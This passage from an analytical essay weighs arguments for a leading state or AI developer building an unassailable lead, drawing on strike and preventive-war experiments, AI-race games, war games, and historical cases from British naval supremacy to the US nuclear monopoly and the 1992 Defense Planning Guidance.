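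The head start also made strikes much more common, and the player who began ahead launched 17 of the 21 strikes. In the other four pairs, the leader neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the follower overtook the leader and then struck. An advocate of building a lead could fairly take those four cases as a warning against complacency.

A wider gap may be safer than a narrow one. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept at least one and a half rockets apart, while 15 of the 21 strikes happened at a gap of half a rocket. However, nine of those 15 strikes came in the first round, when half a rocket was the only possible gap. Among the 21 pairs that got past the first round, six of the 13 with a wide gap ended in a strike, compared with six of the eight with a narrow gap. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the players chose the gaps themselves.

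The rules also prevent a weaker player from striking successfully, so the game shows how tempted a leader is to attack but provides very little evidence about whether a frightened follower would sabotage the leader. In that respect it supports Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly than to prevent someone else's. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, also found the stronger side more aggressive. They had predicted that people would attack most when facing a group, but attacks were most frequent when a group of three faced one person.

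Strikes almost stopped when players couldn't see each other's rockets. In 16 pairs, one player got ahead without either of them knowing it, and all 16 stayed at peace. This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the stronger state attacks on inconclusive evidence. The finding is less reassuring about unseen AI rivals than it looks, because students who attacked a stronger opponent were ruined, while a leader that sabotages a suspected AI laboratory takes a much smaller risk. The spending figures may be more relevant to concentration. Players who couldn't see their opponent's rockets bought about as many as those who could, though almost nobody used them.

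In the version with trade, the players could also bargain each round over how to share AU$7. If they agreed, both could earn more than the lottery paid, but a strike would end the bargaining for good. The share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70% to 27%, even though one side still had a head start. A leader that denies inputs to its rivals gives up some trade with them, and the experiment suggests that this may make conflict more likely.

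### When power is about to shift

Advocates of pre-emptive concentration usually fear a rival that will be stronger later. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports on a game based on that fear, whose three main versions were played by 230 students at Nanjing Audit University in China. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts or fights. Fighting costs each side 5 tokens and the winner takes all 20. In the main version, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but a 30% chance in the second.

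In the first version of the game, a declining player who fought at once could expect 11 tokens. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage, and had no reason to offer much once it was stronger. Declining players fought at once in 56.6% of cases. In a second version, their first-stage chance of winning was 70%, which made fighting worth 9 tokens, so the rising player could offer more than they would expect from fighting. They still fought in 41.0% of cases, and in 25.1% even when the rising player offered all 10.

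The declining players were right to distrust the rising players, who offered an average of less than half a token when they reached the second stage of the main version. When rising players could make a binding offer for both stages, the rate of immediate war fell only to 44.3%, partly because many of them still offered too little. The rate was 31.8% when the binding offer totaled at least 11 tokens.

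When the cost of fighting rose to 9 tokens, preventive war almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. When the cost fell to 1 token, wars became more common. If AI lets a leader sabotage rivals with little loss to itself, the leader might be readier to use sabotage than missiles.

According to Abbink and colleagues' summary of an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011), players in a repeated game fought more preventive wars when future rounds were made to matter more. Concern for the long term often makes people cooperate, but it also makes a coming loss of power look worse. Someone who believes that AI will decide the next century has an especially strong motive to prevent such a loss.

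### Racing to develop a technology

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

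Players who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

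The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and 64% of the time in a 10% version the researchers added later.

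They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. When a player had just played safe in a roughly level race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after such a move.

The evidence on leads is much weaker. In a regression that took account of each player's first choice, being ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move, with a p-value of 0.048, just inside the usual 5% threshold. Without the first choice, the p-value was 0.113. Both figures apply only when both players had played safe in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the estimated effect of being one step further ahead in each situation:

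| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds of an unsafe move, first choice included | Change in odds, first choice left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% | −21% |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −8% | −4% |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +19% | +23% |
| Both unsafe | +23% | +28% |

Some of these sums are probably indistinguishable from zero, but their signs matter for the claim that a lead permits caution. Leaders who had just played unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Since players chose unsafe development more than half the time, both players chose safe development in only a minority of rounds. In simpler regressions that estimate one average effect for all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, though this is not significant at the 5% level either.

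The experiment also didn't assign leads at random. A player gets one step ahead by making two more unsafe moves than the opponent, so leaders have already played less safely than followers. Only the winner can suffer the setback, which gives a leader a selfish reason for caution and lets a player who expects to lose take risks freely. In AI, a disaster caused by the leader could hurt everyone else, so the leader might have less reason to be careful than a leader in this game.

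Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings are exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect, though they gave their paper a more confident title. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, funded some of the work. The experiment offers a hint of support for Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves room for safety, because leaders seemed to remain careful when both sides had been careful until then. It better supports the view that one side's carelessness spreads to the other.

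### From students to governments

The percentages in these experiments can't be applied directly to governments. Small changes to the strike game raised the share who struck from 19% to more than half, and in the Hokkaido experiment 30% of men struck but only 5% of women. Governments also have advisers, reputations and more than two minutes to decide, and they have far more to lose. *Preventive Wars* suggests that greater losses from fighting would restrain them, while the strike games suggest that a greater fear of being hit would make them more likely to strike.

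The differences between versions of a game are better evidence, because the players were otherwise in the same position. The head start, the hidden rockets and the binding offers each changed how often people fought. Anyone who claims that governments would respond in the opposite direction needs to explain why.

A more serious gap is that players in these games never have to decide whether to arm against a rival who may not exist, and no bystander can join the contest out of fear of the leader. The experiments can show how an existing rival reacts to a build-up but not how many new rivals it would create, so they test only part of premise 4, that expansion prevents more rivals than it creates.

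### War games about an AI race

War games allow more players and more kinds of move. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the three lead facilitators' retrospective accounts of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

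The facilitators saw several patterns that count against a secure lead. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. Stealing AI models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves across all the games. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and they made the situation less stable. When companies and governments had split into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its system, much as Katzke and Futerman predicted.

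Restraint was difficult and usually came from the top, through nationalisation or a partnership between a government and its companies. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down. Companies tended to stress safety when speaking to governments but often neglected it internally. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, which is close to the opposite of what a leader seeks when it tries to put itself beyond challenge.

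These lessons depend heavily on how the game works. It puts players in a race from the start, so it can't show whether a leader with no close competitor would provoke others to compete. One of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may affect both how people play and what the facilitators notice. The facilitators were also recalling almost 200 hours of play, and an attack in the final turn is easier to remember than an uneventful session. I think the games are good evidence that people readily think of sabotage by the loser, but poor evidence of how likely it is.

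*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from RAND, reports on six runs of a scenario called *Two Moonshots*. The players advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming that it had already reached AGI.

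The players had to judge whether either claim was credible. They often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many of the recommendations depended on premise 1, that a large enough lead is decisive. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last.

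The link between belief and aggression is plausible, but the exercise can't show which came first. Nobody assigned the players their beliefs, and someone already inclined to confront China might more readily believe in a first-mover advantage. The scenario's second turn also came from an American company rather than Beijing, so the players could recommend racing ahead without facing a Chinese reply.

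## Historical attempts to stay beyond challenge

Past governments that tried to build an unassailable lead had to deal with their rivals' responses, sometimes for decades. Three attempts are unusually well documented: Britain's pursuit of naval supremacy from 1889, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and American military primacy after 1991. In each case, the leading power hoped to discourage challengers, including some it could not yet identify.

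### Britain's two-power standard

In May 1889 the British Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which formally adopted the "two-power standard". This required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then the French and the Russian. Parliament voted £21.5 million over five years for 70 ships, including ten battleships and 42 cruisers. Lord George Hamilton, the navy minister, argued that such a large programme would discourage other powers from building, so that Britain could spend less later. He was making the economists' argument for entry deterrence almost ninety years before Spence. The ships also met two of the conditions for deterrence, since everyone could see them and Britain could hardly reverse the investment.

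Britain was already the strongest naval power when it passed the Naval Defence Act in 1889. The reference publisher EBSCO describes a "thoroughly frightened British public" and a Mediterranean squadron weaker than the French one. But Mullins and Beeler (2016), in *The Royal Navy and the 1889 Naval Defence Act*, used naval intelligence reports to argue that neither the officers nor the civilians at the Admiralty found French and Russian policy or ships alarming. If they are right, the Act was closer to a pre-emptive buildup than to a response to a real threat.

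A year later the Act seemed to be partly working. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records the count Hamilton gave the House of Commons. Since the Act, France had begun four coast-defence ironclads and three cruisers, and Russia two battleships. But France had also abandoned a first-class ironclad, and Russia had dropped two armoured cruisers and two sloops.

Over the next few years, France and Russia together began 12 battleships and planned three more, while Britain had completed ten and was building or planning another three. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, William Gladstone's government thought Britain's lead was now big enough and authorised only one second-class battleship in 1892, although the Admiralty soon wanted up to seven large new ones. In 1894 Britain adopted another programme, which cost over £31 million, so Hamilton's savings never materialised.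 According to the hobby site Naval Gazing (2018), large French and Russian additions in 1898 led Britain to order four more ships.

It is harder to say whether France and Russia would have built these ships anyway. France ordered some of its new cruisers with Italy and Germany in mind. French naval officers also disagreed over whether to build battleships or cheap torpedo boats, so French shipbuilding rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with Britain. The Act clearly failed to deter, but the evidence that it provoked anyone is mostly the timing of the new ships.

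Britain's naval lead still helped it. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, France backed down, partly because its navy was too weak for a war with Britain. France and Russia then ceased to be rivals for reasons other than British shipbuilding. France settled its colonial quarrels with Britain in 1904, and Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in the war of 1904–05.

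### *Dreadnought* and the German challenge

Britain's most dangerous challenger was Germany, which the two-power standard had left out. Churchill Archives Centre's *German Naval Threat* explains that in 1889 the British had France and Russia in mind, with the United States as a future possibility, and did not take Germany seriously as a naval rival. In 1898 Germany passed a law for a fleet of 19 battleships, and in 1900 it doubled the target to 38. Emperor Wilhelm II wanted a navy fit for a colonial power. His naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, reasoned that the fleet did not have to equal Britain's, as long as it was strong enough that Britain would be too weak to face anyone else after beating it. A leader that needs a margin over several rivals at once is especially vulnerable to this strategy.

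In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships carried four heavy guns, and was faster than they were. It made older battleships nearly obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anybody, so a rival could now catch up by matching a handful of new ships instead of dozens of old ones. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who pushed the design through, could reply that the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships, so Britain could only choose whether to be first or second. He was probably right. *Dreadnought* made the naval race with Germany closer, but it can't have started the race, because the first German naval law came eight years earlier.

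In 1908 Germany increased its shipbuilding to four large ships a year. After a public scare in 1909, the British government ordered eight. British naval spending had fallen to about £31 million a year under Fisher but passed £50 million by 1914. By then Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and Germany had begun to spend on its army instead. An advocate of a large lead can fairly call this a success, because Britain outspent Germany until Germany slowed down. But Britain had to narrow its aims to do it. In 1912 it replaced the two-power standard with a 60% margin over Germany alone, and it brought battleships home from the Mediterranean, where it relied increasingly on the French.

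Germans also feared that Britain would attack their fleet before it could grow. In 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and carried off the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that Britain do the same to the German fleet. In February 1905 a junior Admiralty minister, Arthur Lee, said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had begun. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused such panic in the port of Kiel that parents kept their children home from school. The historian Jonathan Steinberg called this fear the "Copenhagen complex".

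Under Debs and Monteiro's model, this fear should have stopped a programme as public as Germany's. The threat made Germans anxious but did not stop them, most likely because it wasn't very credible. The king thought Fisher's idea mad, and no British government adopted it.

Historians dispute who provoked whom. Arthur Marder's classic account treated British policy under Fisher mainly as a response to Germany. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later argued that Fisher worried at least as much about money and about French and Russian threats to British trade. Matthew Seligmann has since defended a view closer to Marder's, arguing that the Admiralty took Germany seriously from early in the century. If Sumida and Lambert are right, Britain alarmed one rival while preparing for others, which is a risk for any leader that arms against challengers in general.

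Britain's naval supremacy ended without a battle when it accepted equality in battleships with the United States under the Washington naval treaty of 1922. Britain had long since stopped sizing its fleet against the American one and could no longer afford to outbuild it.

### Buying up the world's uranium

In April 1945 Major General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, a report titled *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945). He wrote that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer" and world peace would be more likely. He also described an Anglo-American policy of "gaining control of uranium ores throughout the world".

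President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had created the Combined Development Trust for this purpose in June 1944, with $25 million, half from each country. Groves first had to locate the ore. Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how his staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. To avoid questions from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. The richest known deposits were in the Belgian Congo, and in September 1944 Belgium agreed to sell a large quantity of that ore and to accept controls on the rest for ten more years.

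In December 1945 the Trust seemed close to success. Groves reported, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), that its group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. But the group controlled a smaller share of the large low-grade deposits needed for future supply: 60% of those that could soon be developed commercially, and only 35% of those that might be developed in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs", with Russia and Argentina holding the rest. Groves doubted that Russia could use its inferior ores unless it disregarded costs completely.

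Less than eight weeks later, Stalin disregarded them. On 25 January 1946 he met Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records Stalin's instructions to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. According to the historian David Holloway in Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the project employed over 600,000 people by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, most of these in Eastern Europe. Groves had assumed that high costs would keep a rival out, which might have been true of a company but not of a government that valued the bomb as highly as Stalin's did.

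Denying the Soviet Union uranium probably did slow its bomb project. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. A Soviet mission to Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov believed had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had removed 1,000 tons from the future Soviet zone. If 100 tons saved a year, losing ten times as much must have slowed the project, though later supplies would have mattered less than the first. The shortage eased after 1946, when prospectors found large deposits in East Germany. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947 and delivered it two years late, but a faulty production reactor also delayed him, so nobody can say how much of the delay Groves caused.

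The policy also caused friction with Britain. In July 1945 the joint committee that oversaw the Trust allocated all its wartime uranium to the United States. British members complained, in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, that this left their country with no reserve. According to State Department records, Groves also asked the committee to note a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, which meant the Trust would find less ore on the open market.

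Congress went further in 1946 with the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission and stopped the sharing of weapons information with other countries. These included Britain, a close ally whose scientists had helped make the bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. It might well have done so anyway, since it had first resolved to make one in 1941. But by leaving Britain to work alone, the Act gave it another reason to build nuclear weapons, even though the policy was meant to prevent new nuclear powers.

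### When and why Stalin hurried

Archives and memoirs that became available from the late 1980s suggest that the American bomb greatly expanded the Soviet effort but did not start it. Soviet physicists were calculating the conditions for an explosive chain reaction by 1941. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, but the project stayed small. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Kurchatov, Igor V* summarises a letter of September 1944 in which Kurchatov pleaded for more support from Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer worked on the project in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory.

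At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little reaction, but the Nuclear Museum quotes him as telling his advisers afterwards, "They simply want to raise the price." He told them to hurry Kurchatov. The bombing of Hiroshima had a much greater effect. Two weeks later, on 20 August, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with authority over all atomic work, including uranium mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. It also instructed him to organise more spying on foreign bomb projects.

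This is mixed evidence on premise 4, that expansion prevents more rivals than it creates. American success turned a Soviet laboratory project into what officials there called "Problem Number One", so the lead clearly spurred its main rival. But Stalin was alarmed because the United States had built and used a bomb, and a more modest American policy after the war could not have undone that. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb in advance would lead to international control. Holloway came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, although a franker conversation at Potsdam might have reduced the mistrust.

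Stalin hurried to build the bomb because he thought another great war was likely in twenty or thirty years and wanted to be ready for it, not because he expected an American attack. A front-runner that arms against unseen rivals reasons in much the same way. In the meantime, he wanted to stop the United States from gaining any diplomatic advantage from its monopoly. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway suggests that Stalin sometimes raised tension, as in the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, partly to prove that he could not be intimidated. So even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world gave the United States little control over Soviet policy, which counts against premise 1, that a large enough lead is decisive.

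### The estimates of the first Soviet bomb

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the estimates changed:

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
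| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after American analysts circulated their last forecast before the test, which gave a date of mid-1953. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the analysts repeated that date in September, about three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Groves had predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence.

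Much of the error came from trusting the policy of denial. The analysts knew that the Soviet Union had no high-grade ore and assumed that the Trust and the export restrictions of 1946 were working. They then received good evidence to the contrary from a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. He reported that his plant was making exceptionally pure calcium, which the Soviet project could use to extract uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

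In June 1947 the analysts recognised that these shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they concluded that the Soviet Union could not be running a project of that size because its known uranium reserves were too small. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told Truman that earlier estimates of those reserves had been too low. The agency raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could eventually make, but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first.

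Steury also attributes the failure to the analysts' use of the American project as their timetable, which left out what the Soviet Union gained from spies, from German scientists and from knowing that a bomb would work. Several of these mistakes would be easy to repeat. A leader that restricts a rival's supplies is inclined to believe that the restrictions work, and may dismiss signs of progress that its policy seems to rule out. Concentrating power pre-emptively by denying rivals supplies can therefore make premise 2 (a rival could get close unnoticed) more likely to be true.

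### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States did offer to give up its atomic monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Violators would not be able to veto their punishment, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and destroyed first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. The talks failed. Holloway finds it striking that the two governments had not discussed the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and the start of the negotiations.

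Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. There were also practical objections. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to secure peace in August 1950, the government disowned the speech. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs that summer, and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. If such a lead could not deliver an easy victory, a lead has to be extraordinary to count as a decisive strategic advantage.

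Truman chose to build a new lead instead. The government's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it in January 1950. He did not dare let the Soviet Union build one first, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. From February to April, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, the State Department official Paul Nitze led the drafting of NSC 68, a strategy paper that called for massive military spending.

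According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet government had kept its test secret to avoid a reaction like this. Holloway thinks the American build-up during the Korean War then led Stalin to authorise a large expansion of the Eastern European armies. Each side recorded its alarm at the other's precautions, making this one of the clearest examples of a security dilemma in the archives.

The hydrogen bomb is a weaker example. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, were already studying one before Truman's decision, so American restraint might have achieved little. The lead was also short. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design nine months later and a true two-stage bomb in November 1955. The lead therefore lasted either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts, compared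 with four years for the atomic bomb.

### Preventing a new rival after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Pentagon officials were drafting the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets priorities for the armed forces. *One World, No Rivals* (Middle East Research and Information Project, 1992) printed excerpts from the draft of 18 February 1992. The draft's first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival", in the former Soviet Union or elsewhere. The drafters could not say who the rival would be, but they listed Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory and Southwest Asia as regions that no hostile power should dominate. The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), calls the leaked excerpts a blueprint for extending unchallenged American supremacy.

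Supporters could imagine specific rivals. Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who thought the alternative was "a nuclear Germany dominating Europe" and Japanese aircraft carriers in the Strait of Malacca. Neither seems very likely in hindsight, though American protection may be part of the reason.

The plan combined strength with reassurance. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) shows that in an early draft officials sought weapons a "generation ahead" of everyone else's. Sullivan abandoned this kind of fixed margin thirty years later. Officials also wanted forces stationed abroad and a missile defence. But they intended to respect the interests of Japan and Western Europe enough that neither would feel any need to challenge American leadership. Most plans for an unassailable lead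 in AI include much less of this reassurance.

After a recipient leaked the draft in March 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) reported that the draft rejected calls to share power with other countries. Some analysts warned that its "chauvinistic tone" might encourage other powers to buy advanced weapons and catch up. Officials removed the words about a new rival but kept most of the ideas. In The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office wrote the draft, recalls Defence Secretary Dick Cheney calling it "brilliant".

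Ten years later President George W. Bush stated the aim openly. At West Point in June 2002 he said that America intended to keep "military strengths beyond challenge", which would make arms races pointless. His National Security Strategy, published that September, promised forces strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from building up their militaries in the hope of surpassing or equalling American power.

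### Wohlforth's argument and the case of China

The political scientist William Wohlforth had already provided a theory for this policy in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that states fight over first place only when more than one has a chance of holding it. Earlier leaders were ahead in some kinds of power and behind in others. Britain, for example, ruled the seas but had a small army, so challengers could hope to overtake it. The United States led in wealth, technology and military power all at once. Other states could see that balancing against it would be expensive and futile, and they had good reason to stay on friendly terms. The wide gap also made it hard for anyone to misjudge who would win a war, which Wohlforth considered a common cause of conflict.

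The United States is far from the other great powers, but they are close to one another. He also argued that if one of them began a serious build-up, its neighbours would feel threatened long before the United States did, and would balance against it instead of against Washington.

On Wohlforth's theory, the British case supports building a larger lead, since Britain's margin was never wide enough to end rivals' hope of challenging it. The record after 1991 partly supports him. Germany and Japan did not arm against the United States, and no two great powers went to war. But American allies also had American protection and traded heavily with the United States, and several great powers had nuclear weapons, so the gap in power is only one of several possible explanations for the peace.

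Nuno Monteiro, who later built the secret-arming model with Debs, pointed to a danger of dominance that Wohlforth had underrated. Without a rival great power to restrain it, the dominant state is free to fight weaker states, which have reason to seek nuclear weapons because nobody can protect them. Monteiro noted that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but over a quarter of the time the country had spent at war. On his account, American dominance made enemies of small states, including North Korea, even as it discouraged great powers from becoming rivals.

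China is the hardest case for the strategy. In 1993, two years after American forces defeated Iraq, China adopted a new military strategy for high-technology local wars. The political scientist Taylor Fravel attributes that change mainly to what the Gulf War had shown about modern fighting. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis in 1996, and in 1999 its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. China then bought and built missiles and submarines that could keep American ships away from its coast.

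American power therefore strongly influenced what China bought, but the evidence that it raised total Chinese military spending is weaker. For most of this period China spent roughly 2% or less of its national income on its armed forces, so its military budget grew mainly because its economy did. A government that felt acutely threatened would probably have raised that share. China would have wanted a modern army to threaten Taiwan and deal with its neighbours even if the United States had been weaker. The nuclear build-up fits the provocation theory better. American officials estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and many analysts connect this partly to fear that American missile defences and precision weapons could disarm a small arsenal.

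The United States also never tried very hard to keep China poor. It supported Chinese entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies invested heavily in Chinese factories. An advocate can reasonably say that the strategy of 1992 was only half tried, because the United States expanded its own forces without denying inputs to its most likely rival. But denial might have turned China hostile sooner and cost American firms a great deal.

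In 2018 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy made competition with China and Russia its top priority. The United States still spends far more than China on its military, but it now has the kind of rival that the 1992 draft was meant to prevent. Its lead gave it about 25 years without such a rival, far longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted.

### How AI differs from ships and uranium

Rivals can count each other's warships. Hamilton could tell the Commons which ships France and Russia had started and which they had cancelled. Even a secret uranium project needed mines, trains and tons of calcium, and American analysts received the shipping manifests, though they misread them. AI capability is much harder to measure, as Rendall and colleagues point out. This makes Wohlforth's theory difficult to apply to AI, because the theory holds that a wide gap keeps the peace only if everyone can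 see it.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb used that design. But the Soviet Union still had to find ore, build reactors and employ hundreds of thousands of people before it could test a bomb. Someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters needs only the chips to run it.

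Denying rivals advanced chips is more likely to work than denying them uranium was. Once Stalin stopped caring about cost, Soviet prospectors found more ore than American geologists had believed existed. A country cut off from advanced chips has to develop its own industry, and only a few companies know how to make the most difficult machines that industry needs. That could take much longer than opening a mine, though Groves was just as confident that Soviet industry would be slow to catch up.

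The last difference is who makes the decisions. Groves ran the American bomb project and bought its ore, and Parliament paid for the ships of 1889. Frontier models are built by private companies, which largely use their own money, sell to customers abroad and compete with one another. A government that wants an unassailable national lead needs the cooperation of companies that may each want such a lead for themselves. Private shipyards also built battleships, but only when a government ordered one, whereas an AI company can train and release a frontier model on its own initiative.

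## How well leaders have judged rivals they could not see

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it arrived. That mistake supports premise 2, that a rival could reach decisive power unnoticed. But governments have also armed against rivals that were much weaker than they believed, and have gone to war with one that had already disarmed. Correct estimates rarely become famous, so the well-known cases can't show how often intelligence fails. They are better evidence of why it fails and what leaders do as a result.

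### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Within months Germany had a uranium project and had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it controlled. Refugee physicists, who knew how good their former colleagues were, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In 1942, leaders of the American effort thought Germany could be as much as a year ahead. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoirs that without definite evidence to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry.

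The Americans were right about what the Germans knew but overestimated how hard they were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. A few small groups kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team did in Chicago in December 1942.

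The assumption was reasonable in 1942, but Groves's rule made it hard to revise, because only positive proof could lower the estimate. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but Groves still wanted more evidence. His Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe, found the proof in Strasbourg in November 1944. There its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one.

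The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. It employed more than 100,000 people, and its planners had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The United States had built its bomb out of fear of a German bomb that did not exist, and the American bomb then led Stalin to commit Soviet industry to building one.

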